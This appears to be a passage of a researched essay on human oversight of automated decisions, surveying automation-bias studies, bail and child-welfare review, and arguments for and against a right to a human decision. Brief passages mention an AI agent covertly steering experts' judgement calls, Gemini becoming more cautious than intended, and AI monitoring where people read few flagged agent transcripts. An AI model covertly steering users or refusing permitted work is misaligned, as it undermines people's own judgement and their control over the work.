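Hiring gives a cleaner test of automation bias, because researchers can match candidates' qualifications and see whether a recommendation changes who gets chosen. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each screening, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two of the men were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

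In this design, anyone paying attention rejects the unqualified man, so the only real choice is whether to leave out a white or a non-white candidate from the other four. If race plays no part, participants should pick a white majority about half the time. They did so in the round with no AI recommendations, and again when the recommendations treated both groups equally.

Participants chose a white majority for well-paid jobs 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates for them, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. In a version with a subtler bias, the AI favoured white candidates for these jobs in about 74% of cases, and participants favoured them in 75%. Wilson and colleagues had based the AI's rate on the behaviour of real language models. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices.

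The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. A more important limit is that the qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean hiring someone worse. A tip from any source was a reasonable way to break the tie. The experiment does not show that people would follow the AI if it recommended a clearly weaker candidate. Participants did reject the unqualified man, but the AI never recommended him.

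But discrimination is hardest to see when candidates are tied. No single choice in the experiment was wrong, and a careful reviewer who rechecked any one shortlist would have found three suitable people on it. The unfairness existed only in the pattern across hundreds of shortlists, and a person who reviews cases one at a time cannot catch that kind of error, even if they are free to override any decision.

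### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can follow a machine's wrong suggestion despite years of training, even though they can usually see the same evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside a category suggested by what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the scans when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

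The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool than without it. One plausible reason is that skilled readers can find cancers the software does not mark, but pay less attention to unmarked areas when they use it.

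Explaining an AI's advice does not reliably help people reject it when it is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for the cause. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Showing them which parts of the patient's X-ray the model had relied on did not restore their accuracy, even when those parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

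All these clinicians looked at the patient's information before answering, but doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed refusals without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Software compared the tests and treatments on each claim with those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and passed mismatches to a company doctor. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

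Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The software did simple matching and was far from current AI, and many of the refusals may have been correct under the policies. But nobody can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so doctors cannot have settled these claims by judging each case. The timing proves rubber-stamping here, while a 97% approval rate does not prove it for Claude Code.

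### Judges who do disagree

Many bail judges, by contrast, often override their tools. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions, and an algorithm predicts the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Researchers can see how released defendants behaved but not what detained defendants would have done if released, which is the main statistical obstacle to studying these decisions.

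Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way around this obstacle. They found that, like Anna, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, as Tom does.

A judge who overrides the algorithm is using the final say, but the defendant isn't necessarily better off. Some judges also know something the algorithm doesn't, which the average obscures. A court that banned overrides would therefore lose the good ones, but praising a high override rate would mostly encourage bad overrides.

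Judges also respond to how a tool presents its output. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, an account of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) stresses that the decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not.

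If the recommendation gave the judges no new information about the defendant, something else must have changed their decisions. Albright argues that the recommendation changed how much blame they risked for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on their own judgement can be blamed if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it. Judges can defer deliberately for this reason. Because such deference does not come from trusting the machine too much, warnings about automation bias would do little to change it.

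### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

Researchers knew about these problems long before current AI. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task with automated help. Of 40 participants, 39 followed wrong automated directions, although there were signs that the directions were wrong and the participants could have checked.

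*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying cases, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

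A person who could tell when the machine was wrong would improve on its decisions even if the machine were better overall. The meta-analysis suggests that people are poor at spotting its errors, and the bail judges show the same weakness in real decisions. People seem to be better at it when they know the subject well enough to outperform the machine, which helps explain why a final say can be valuable in one job and useless in another.

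The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, before people commonly worked with AI agents, and most used tasks with a right answer. Researchers have since begun to study judgement calls that experts can reasonably settle in different ways. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts went with the option that their AI agent covertly favoured 86% of the time. Both options were defensible, so this figure is evidence about whether the analysts or the agent made the choice, not an error rate.

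### People who keep their own judgement

The strongest counter-evidence comes from child welfare work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. A tool uses county records to give them a score for the child's long-term risk. For a time, a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some families, and the staff did not know.

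*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff treated wrong and right scores from a tool. Like Tom and unlike Anna, staff disagreed with the tool selectively. Their decisions responded to it, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The call screeners had two advantages over the other reviewers. They had heard what the caller said, which the score did not take into account, and they could look at the family's records themselves. Participants in the hiring experiment had only what was on the screen, where four candidates looked alike. The screening study shows that human review can catch errors, but it covers one office and one fault, so screeners elsewhere might not do as well.

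People can also be hard to persuade when the decision is about their own values. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who served as advisers. Neither kind of advice changed how much participants chose to give.

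Unlike a diagnosis, a donation depends on the chooser's own preferences, so someone who wants to keep £50 needs no expertise to decide. The participants who received advice also stated a preference before the conversation, which may have helped them keep to it. But people who sent a suspension letter they hadn't asked for were also deciding about their own affairs. Their letter was already written and they only had to press send, whereas the donors still had to choose an amount.

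### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that they fail to help and also do harm.

The argument starts from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting a bad recommendation or correcting a bias. Requiring oversight therefore gives little protection but reassures the public. An agency can then adopt a tool it could not otherwise have defended, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool and the company that built it. Zheng and colleagues describe the same danger in research teams, where a person may be answerable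 for results they could not meaningfully control.

The Home Office defends its asylum tools by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions, which fits Green's description. When asked whether the summaries are good enough, it points to the people who will be responsible if they are not.

A defender of oversight rules can reply that the alternative may be worse. An agency determined to automate might do so without any reviewer, and even a reviewer who catches one error in ten spares some people a wrong decision. Anna catches three wrong refusals. But this reply works only if she does little damage elsewhere and the agency would have used the tool anyway. If the tool was approved because of the promised review, the comparison should include the 30 wrong refusals as well as the three she catches.

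The Allegheny study is a better reply because it shows review working, but Green does not need to claim that review always fails. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification. Under this rule, the Allegheny screeners would count in the agency's favour, and Cigna's 1.2 seconds would count against it. The dispute is then about who has the burden of proof, and it seems right to place it on the agency, which controls the reviewers' working conditions and holds the records.

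### What makes review work

Time is the condition that organisations most often fail to provide. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto what the computer proposed, as Cummings notes, and they had confusing displays and too little training. Review inside AI companies is also limited. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work that monitors flag each week, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Organisations often buy AI to save staff time, but a review as thorough as an unaided decision uses up most of the time saved.

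More time would not have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* if they did not know which test to run. Reviewers need evidence from outside the system they are reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop helps only if they "can independently see into the loop". If an agent writes the code, runs the tests and reports the results, its reviewer has no independent evidence, whereas the Allegheny screener had the phone call.

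Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. A radiologist who has already written down a category will notice if the AI's is different. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them least. Deciding first suits reviewers who have knowledge to contribute. Poor reviewers may commit to a wrong answer and then reject good advice, and most of the bail judges would have done better to accept the advice.

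Evidence for training is mixed. Cummings cites one study in which it reduced automation bias and another in which it did not. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they screened CVs. Taking the test led them to select candidates who went against the stereotype 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, and such a test does not address errors unrelated to race. Making people answer for their work has better support. In flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation errors and performed better overall.

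Accountability can backfire if it applies only to people who disagree. If an office requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval, approving becomes quicker and safer. Albright suspects this pressure exists in the bail courts. The office could ask for a short reason for every decision, or for overrides and a sample of approvals, and could make sure that a justified override never counts against anyone. Allegheny's screeners did disagree even though they needed extra approval to do so, but it is hard to know how many others gave up.

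Adding more reviewers may not help. Cummings points to research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, and suggests designing systems so that as few people as possible share a decision. Two reviewers who must both sign, like those on Uber's fraud team, may each assume that the other has read the file. They are more useful if each decides before seeing the other's answer.

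None of these conditions guarantees a good reviewer, so an organisation has to test reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their ordinary work and seeing who catches them. In the benefits office, 30 planted wrongful refusals would be enough to separate Anna, who would catch about 3, from Tom, who would catch about 18. The office would have to make sure that no planted case reached a real applicant. It should also plant correct refusals, because a reviewer who overrides everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Planting errors regularly might also improve reviewing, if people look harder when they expect to find something.

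An employer could test for a bias like the one in the hiring experiment by sending the same CVs through with the names changed, or by varying the AI's recommendation at random among equally good candidates, and seeing whether the choices change too. Planting errors cannot reveal this kind of bias, because no single shortlist in the experiment was wrong.

An office that runs these tests may find that its reviewers catch one error in ten. It could then give them more time, better evidence or fewer cases, and test again. If the result doesn't improve, the office has no grounds for telling applicants that a person checks the machine's work, and it has to justify using the tool by its accuracy alone.

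## Why should a person decide if a machine decides better?

If a reviewer's only job is to catch a machine's mistakes, an organisation has no reason to keep one who adds more mistakes than they remove. Suppose a hospital has to decide which of 1,000 patients should have a risky operation. Its doctors, working alone, get 100 of these decisions wrong, and an AI system gets 60 wrong. Thirty patients would get the wrong decision either way. Switching to the AI would correct the decision for 70 patients and introduce a wrong one for 30 others, so on accuracy alone the hospital should switch.

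Anyone who still wants a doctor to decide needs an argument that doesn't depend on the machine's errors. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several, but some of them don't show that a person should decide. A patient may need somebody to compensate her for harm or explain the decision to her, but somebody can do either without having made the decision.

### Weizenbaum's prohibition

An early argument of this kind comes from Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Joseph Weizenbaum was the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. He separated deciding, a computation that someone could in principle program, from choosing, which takes judgement. He accepted that computers could make a judge's or a psychiatrist's decisions, and could even get some of them right. His objection can be set out in three steps:

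1. A decision of this kind must rest on grounds that a human being could accept.
2. Whatever intelligence a computer acquires will be alien to human concerns, so its grounds will never be acceptable.
3. Computers therefore ought not to make such decisions, even when they reach the correct answer.

Moor disputed Weizenbaum's claim that the bases for a computer's decisions must always be unacceptable. Weizenbaum treated computers as outsiders to human affairs, but Moor replied that an outsider may lack only information. A foreign doctor can be more competent to treat an illness than anyone in the patient's community, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at treating infections. Moor also said Weizenbaum did not make clear whether a computer's "bases" are its internal workings or the justifications it can give. A computer might one day justify a criminal sentence with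 detailed precedents and a fine theory of justice. Moor did not predict this, but he thought only evidence could settle the question.

That exchange also affects what it means for a machine to decide "better". Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, such as betting on a horse, from decisions under fuzzy standards, such as grading an essay. A gambler's record shows whether he picks winners, but nobody can count a professor's wrong grades that way, so people have to look at the reasons for the grades. The hospital can count its errors because patients recover or don't, but a court can't count its wrong sentences, so it is much harder to show that an AI sentences better than a judge.

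Moor's reply is still incomplete because the foreign doctor's competence proves only the ability to decide, which Moor himself distinguishes from the power to decide. Weizenbaum was arguing about power, since he said computers ought not to have these tasks even if they could perform them. But he gave little reason for withholding that power beyond insisting that computers are alien, and he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

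### Moor's dubious maxims

Moor looked for a better rule by testing three that sound sensible, which he called "dubious maxims". One is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. It explains why nobody should let a computer choose which shoe they put on first. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many lives, people's wish to make those decisions themselves would be a poor reason to let patients die.

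Another maxim would keep computers out of any decision that people make more competently. Moor thought it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers if this spared people boring or dangerous work, such as some factory jobs or long space flights. His reasoning also supports letting people decide when machines decide better. If people may give up some accuracy to avoid tedium, they may also give up some for the sake of respect or self-government.

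The remaining maxim, which Moor found the most reasonable, would forbid computers from making decisions that people cannot override. As a counterexample, he imagined computers driving cars so much better than people do that deaths fall sharply, but the accident rate soars whenever someone overrides them. In that case, he saw a persuasive moral argument for removing the override.

The example works partly because a crash is a clear failure, a bad override can kill other people, and a passenger who can't grab the wheel loses little. Even without an override on each journey, the passenger still chooses the destination, and the public has the final say over whether such cars are allowed on the road. A court could also remove the human override from bail decisions, but a defendant has more at stake than a passenger who wants to steer.

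Moor concluded that people should use computers wherever this serves their goals better, but that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them. People judge every other decision by those goals, so they would have no standard left for judging a computer that changed them. Moor's example was a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of humans.

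### Can people keep values out of the machine?

This boundary assumes that people can settle the values first and then hand over the remaining decisions. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a reassessment of Moor's paper, she argues that values are intertwined with computer decision making, so nobody can keep them out in the way Moor wanted.

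The hospital's AI, for example, has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary operation against the harm of leaving someone untreated. A small change in this weight changes which patients are listed for surgery, and setting the weight means ranking basic values. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a similar example from banking. A bank may prefer a credit model that rules out risky borrowers to one that assesses risk accurately, even if the model rejects some people who would have repaid.

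A defender of Moor can answer that people chose the bank's priority and the software only applied it. That answer works when somebody has written the priority down, but less well when a system turns a general instruction into behaviour that nobody chose. In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator added hidden instructions to users' requests to make its pictures of people diverse. When users asked for people in German army uniforms from 1943, it produced a racially diverse group. A Google executive said the model had also become far more cautious than the company intended. Google's staff had chosen diversity as a value, but not how much weight the model would give it.

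Moor's prohibition is therefore hard to use for sorting out which decisions a computer may make. It makes more sense as a duty to look for the value choices inside a system and change the wrong ones. Moor came close to saying this. He held that computers bear no moral or legal responsibility, so people have to keep asking how a computer has demonstrated its competence and why it should decide in a particular situation. He warned that economic pressure could stop them asking. But people can fulfil this duty by controlling the system, without deciding each patient's case.

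### Someone to answer for it

Another worry is the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. People usually blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control. A machine that learns may cause harm in ways neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so blaming either of them seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless. One way to close the gap is to have a doctor decide, because the doctor can then answer for the result.

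Greater accuracy does not close the gap, because the hospital's AI would still fail 60 patients. The law can meet some of those patients' needs by making the hospital or the manufacturer pay without proof that anyone was at fault, as it often does with defective products. That would also give both a reason to improve the system.

Blame is harder to reassign, because it requires someone who knew or should have known. Still, managers who adopt a system with a measured error rate know roughly how many patients its errors will affect, though not which ones. They know much less about an untested system, and in that case it is fair to blame the people who skipped the tests.

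*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that computers' decisions differ in kind from people's, even when they are no worse, because computers are not moral agents. A person harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged them, but they can't say this of a computer, which can't understand what pain or death means to a conscious being. That may be true of the software, but moral agents run the hospitals that use it, and a patient can say that those people wronged her by relying on it.

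Having a doctor sign only so that there is someone to blame would be worse than leaving no one responsible. Karen Yeung, in a 2019 Council of Europe report that Susienka quotes, calls people in that position "moral crumple zones".

In reply to worries like Matthias's, John Danaher (2022) argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic in that every option wrongs someone. If two patients with equally strong claims need the only ventilator, the family of the patient who doesn't get it has a real grievance, and the doctor may carry the burden of the decision for years, although no choice would have been right. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden.

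This reply works well for the ventilator, but few decisions are like that. Most decisions about whether to refuse an operation or a benefit have a better and a worse answer, and a responsibility gap there would protect careless people. Even with the ventilator, somebody has to write the rule the machine applies, and that person can be asked to defend it.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka thinks that someone ought to carry the burden that Danaher would lift. When a court sends a person to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life, and deserves to hear it from them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. The argument relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. It can be set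 out as follows:

1. Doctors owe recognition respect to their patients, and judges to defendants, because of the relationship between them.
2. In a grave decision, showing this respect requires a moral agent to take on the judgement as their own, aware of what it will do to this person.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it is not self-conscious and does not share human vulnerability.
4. A doctor or judge who only reports the system's output has not done it either.

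It follows that handing over the decision fails the patient or defendant, even if human experts would agree with every answer the AI gave.

Many human decisions fail this standard too. The Cigna doctors who signed refusals without reading them did not take on anything as their own. Susienka can accept this, because the argument requires more than a human signature. But a law requiring a person to decide would then not be enough to secure the respect Susienka wants.

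Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That is too strong. A patient who learns that nine in ten people with her condition die during the operation has learned something important about her case, and her doctor would rely on the same figure. A better objection is that a system may use only the statistics and miss a fact about her that it could have obtained.

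Susienka's argument identifies a loss that can be outweighed, since she allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. She would have public deliberation settle which decisions carry a right to a human decision. She also worries that people who stop deciding may feel less responsible for their society, but that concern belongs to the argument from self-government.

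### A judge who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that arguments based on human skill at catching machine errors will "wear thin" as technology improves. They defend human judgement on the basis of democratic equality instead. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to the effects of such judgements. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be the defendant, and knowing this gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of God". The verdict is then something that citizens impose on one another as equals.

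An AI judge will never face prison, so no improvement in accuracy could make its role and the defendant's reversible. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Of the three arguments, this one most clearly requires a person to decide, because explaining a machine's verdict kindly or compensating someone for a wrong one would not make the roles reversible.

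This argument also applies to the fewest decisions. It fits a jury well and a professional judge less well, since a judge could be prosecuted but will probably never need disability benefits. It hardly fits hospitals. A surgeon may fall ill, but patients do not take turns operating, and surgeons get their authority from their training.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions whether courts need role-reversibility, arguing that it is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if one purpose is to stop the powerful from imposing harsh rules that will never affect them, it may be enough that the legislators who adopt an AI judge would have to appear before it too. This argument is weaker if citizens value judging one another for its own sake, not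 just for the restraint it produces.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez defend human decisions by appealing to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. But a person could have the power to show mercy without deciding every case. A governor can pardon a prisoner without having sat on the jury, and could do the same for someone convicted by a machine. The argument from mercy therefore requires only that a person can lighten the result afterwards, whereas role-reversibility itself requires a human verdict.

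### The case against a right to a human decision

According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and others, which together govern most of the world's population, have endorsed some right to have a person with final authority review important decisions made by algorithms. Philosophers have been slower to agree on the basis for such a right.

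In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against such a right. Huq considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the kind of reasoning that the state owes them, and wider effects on society, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Even so, supporters of the right sometimes cite the article, and Susienka lists it among those that advocate the right.

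The argument against a human final say starts with errors. Huq had no hospital figures, but he cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it. He also points to US federal sentencing, where judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In 2020, Huq thought there was no strong evidence yet of automation bias with machine learning. Later experiments, such as those with mammograms and CVs, have found it, which strengthens his doubts about relying on a human reviewer.

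The hardest case for Huq comes from the writer Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas by mistake, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. She got help only when one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that others like her should be able to reach such a person.

Huq answers that people like Catherine Taylor would not be the only ones to use a right of appeal. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they deserve to win, and a reviewer can't easily tell an honest story from a false one. Some undeserving applicants would then get housing that others need. Correcting one case at a time may also delay repairs to the system that produces the mistakes. Every system makes some mistakes, including criminal trials, so Huq would ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, rather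 than whether it got her case wrong. The 30 patients whom only the AI would fail would get the same answer, which is hard to hear.

Huq argues most forcefully about dignity. An applicant who goes before an official may have to watch a powerful stranger air her flaws and rank her in a few minutes, and the official may simply dislike her. A machine doesn't judge her in that sense. Some people find it easier to talk to an automated therapist because they don't feel judged, which gives this some support. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, gives the example of eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Customers who have used the tool are more likely to use eBay again than those who never had a dispute. But they may just be eBay's most active customers, and a dispute over a parcel is much less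 serious than losing a home.

Huq notes that people get no explanation for many official acts, such as street stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases. A second program may explain a complex algorithm's result better than a person could. He suspects that the remaining case for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference for dealing with a human being, which our children may not share.

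Instead of that right, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one made by a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual performance standards. People would enforce it through tests and audits of the whole system. He would still keep machines out of decisions that have an ethical element or too little data. He did not think machines would be able to make ethical decisions in the foreseeable future. But he wrote in 2020, before systems like ChatGPT could produce fluent moral argument, so a limit based on technical weakness now looks less secure.

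Huq's case is stronger against an individual legal right that applies to every automated decision than against giving particular decisions to people. He accepts that keeping a person involved in drone strikes might prevent a rapid increase in killing, and that human judges help the law to adapt. His answer to Taylor is also incomplete. Audits might have spared the next applicant, but Taylor still needed somebody with the power to correct her record. Her case supports letting people contest decisions, which doesn't require a person to make the first decision.

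### Has the patient been respected?

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is one of the 70 whom the doctors would misjudge but the AI would not. Her doctor listened to her, thought hard about what the decision would mean for her, and wrongly advised against the operation. The AI would have recommended it, but hospital policy left the decision entirely to humans. Her doctor did everything that bearing the moral weight of the decision requires, yet Ruth is worse off than if the AI had decided.

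This is hard to call respect. A doctor who ignored a blood test because diagnosis ought to be a human judgement would fail in the duty of care that Susienka's own argument depends on. The AI's recommendation is a better test than the ones the doctor already uses. If Ruth had known the error rates and still asked for the doctor's judgement alone, the doctor could have honoured her choice, but the hospital made that choice for her.

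Now suppose the AI rightly decides against the operation for another patient, Paul, and he learns this from an automated letter. The decision was correct, so he has no complaint about accuracy or liability. But he may be dying, and nobody has asked whether the file is his or made sure he understands why surgery would make things worse. He needs a person to explain the decision and answer his questions.

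Susienka would ask for more, because a doctor who only explains the AI's decision is reporting it. Paul's doctor would have to be free to reject the decision, but a doctor who often does so will harm more patients than she saves. The hospital could reduce the harm by allowing rejections only for reasons missing from the AI's data, such as a symptom that appeared yesterday. The doctor would then check that the recommendation fits Paul before endorsing it, much as she does with a laboratory result. This is a human decision, though a smaller one than doctors are used to making, and it preserves most of the AI's advantage.

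The same solution would not satisfy someone on trial. A conviction blames the defendant on behalf of other citizens, which is more than a prediction or classification. An official who reads out a machine's verdict has not judged anyone. Even Huq allows that machines may be unsuited to decisions whose main purpose is to assign blame.

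## Should a person decide when the result cannot be undone?

Most consequential decisions, unlike a conviction, do not blame anyone. Some may still seem to need a person to decide because they cannot be undone. An amputation is permanent even if the surgeon later learns that the leg would have healed.

### What an irreversible act destroys

Two results from economics explain why permanent acts call for extra caution, and Li (2026) applies them to AI in *Metis AI*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an act is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to choose differently as information arrives has a value, which they called quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) compared a permanent commitment to exercising a financial option, because both use up a choice that the holder could have kept for later.

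Suppose a patient has a badly infected foot. Her doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that only amputation will work and a 40% chance that the foot will heal without it. Either mistake would do 100 units of harm. Amputating today has an expected harm of 40 (0.4 × 100), and never amputating has an expected harm of 60. Based on those two numbers, the doctor should amputate.

But a scan in two days will show whether the foot is lost. Waiting for it adds 10 in pain and risk, and the doctor then makes the right choice either way. Operating today would therefore be 30 worse than waiting, the difference between 40 and 10, because a scan is no use once the foot has gone. Being able to wait also means that she should operate today only if she is more than 90% sure that the foot is lost, rather than more than 50% sure. If the treatment were a drug that she could stop without lasting harm, she could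 start it today and change it if the scan showed she was wrong.

Li concludes that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early, because they treat a decision as a single calculation. A program that compares only 40 with 60 would do so, but the 10 is also an expected cost, and a program that includes the scan would wait. The economists' argument for waiting for information applies equally to a person and a machine. One of Li's examples is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. A second program that checks each order against the firm's limits might catch such a slip more reliably than a tired trader.

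### When a reviewer is worth the cost

The case for having a person decide therefore depends on what that person can find out or notice before the act takes effect. Suppose an AI system errs in 2% of cases, a wrong act costs 100, and human review costs 0.5 per case. The average saving from review per case is the error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches times the cost of a wrong act.

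| Cost of a wrong act | Share of errors caught | Saving per case | Does review at 0.5 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (permanent) | Half | 1 | Yes |
| 10 (reversible) | Half | 0.1 | No |
| 100 (permanent) | A tenth | 0.2 | No |

If the act is reversible, even a perfect reviewer would save only 0.2 per case, less than the review costs. If it is permanent, review is worthwhile only when the reviewer catches more than a quarter of the errors. The programmers in Anthropic's test, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would fall short of that. A good reviewer is more valuable when the result is permanent, but permanence doesn't improve a reviewer's ability to catch errors.

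With the same numbers and no review, making a permanent act reversible saves 1.8 per case, because errors cost 2 if the act is permanent and 0.2 if it is reversible. The reviewer who catches half the errors saves only 0.5 after the cost of her time. An organisation would therefore do better to make the act reversible if that costs less than 1.3 per case. It might keep deleted files for a month, hold large payments for a day, or continue a benefit until the appeal is over. It makes sense to look for such a change before assigning someone to approve each act, and to save the best reviewers for acts that cannot be made reversible.

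### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* turns the criterion into a rule for federal departments. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Even a summary shown to an officer counts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the rule may also extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or make transactions. Departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels. The April 2023 text describes the effects that decisions at each level will often have.

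| Level | Effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software alone |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

For levels III and IV, the "final decision must be made by a human," and people must also intervene at specific points along the way.

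The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the human final decision at both upper levels. It added that people review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and can override it. An official who signed without reading would not meet that standard. The draft also had departments record overrides and use them to find problems. This is useful, but a count of overrides alone would not distinguish Anna from Tom.

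The questionnaire matters as much as the rule because it determines the level. In the October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a system can score up to 169 risk points. Questions about a decision's effects, including how reversible and lasting they are, account for at most 52 of these, or 31%. Level III starts at 51%, so a system with the worst possible score for its effects and no other points would be at level II, where software may decide alone. This case is unlikely, since a system with grave effects would probably also score points for its data or its algorithm. Still, the questions about data can add as many as 55 points, more than the questions about effects.

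Departments can also lower the score by reporting strong safeguards, which earn a 15% deduction. A system with 95 points would drop from 56% to 48%, and so from level III to level II. Some safeguards, such as a working appeal process, make harm easier to repair, but consulting the right experts does not help someone the government has already deported by mistake. Under the tool's instructions, departments also pick the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the opposite approach, since not knowing whether a harm is permanent is a reason to be more careful.

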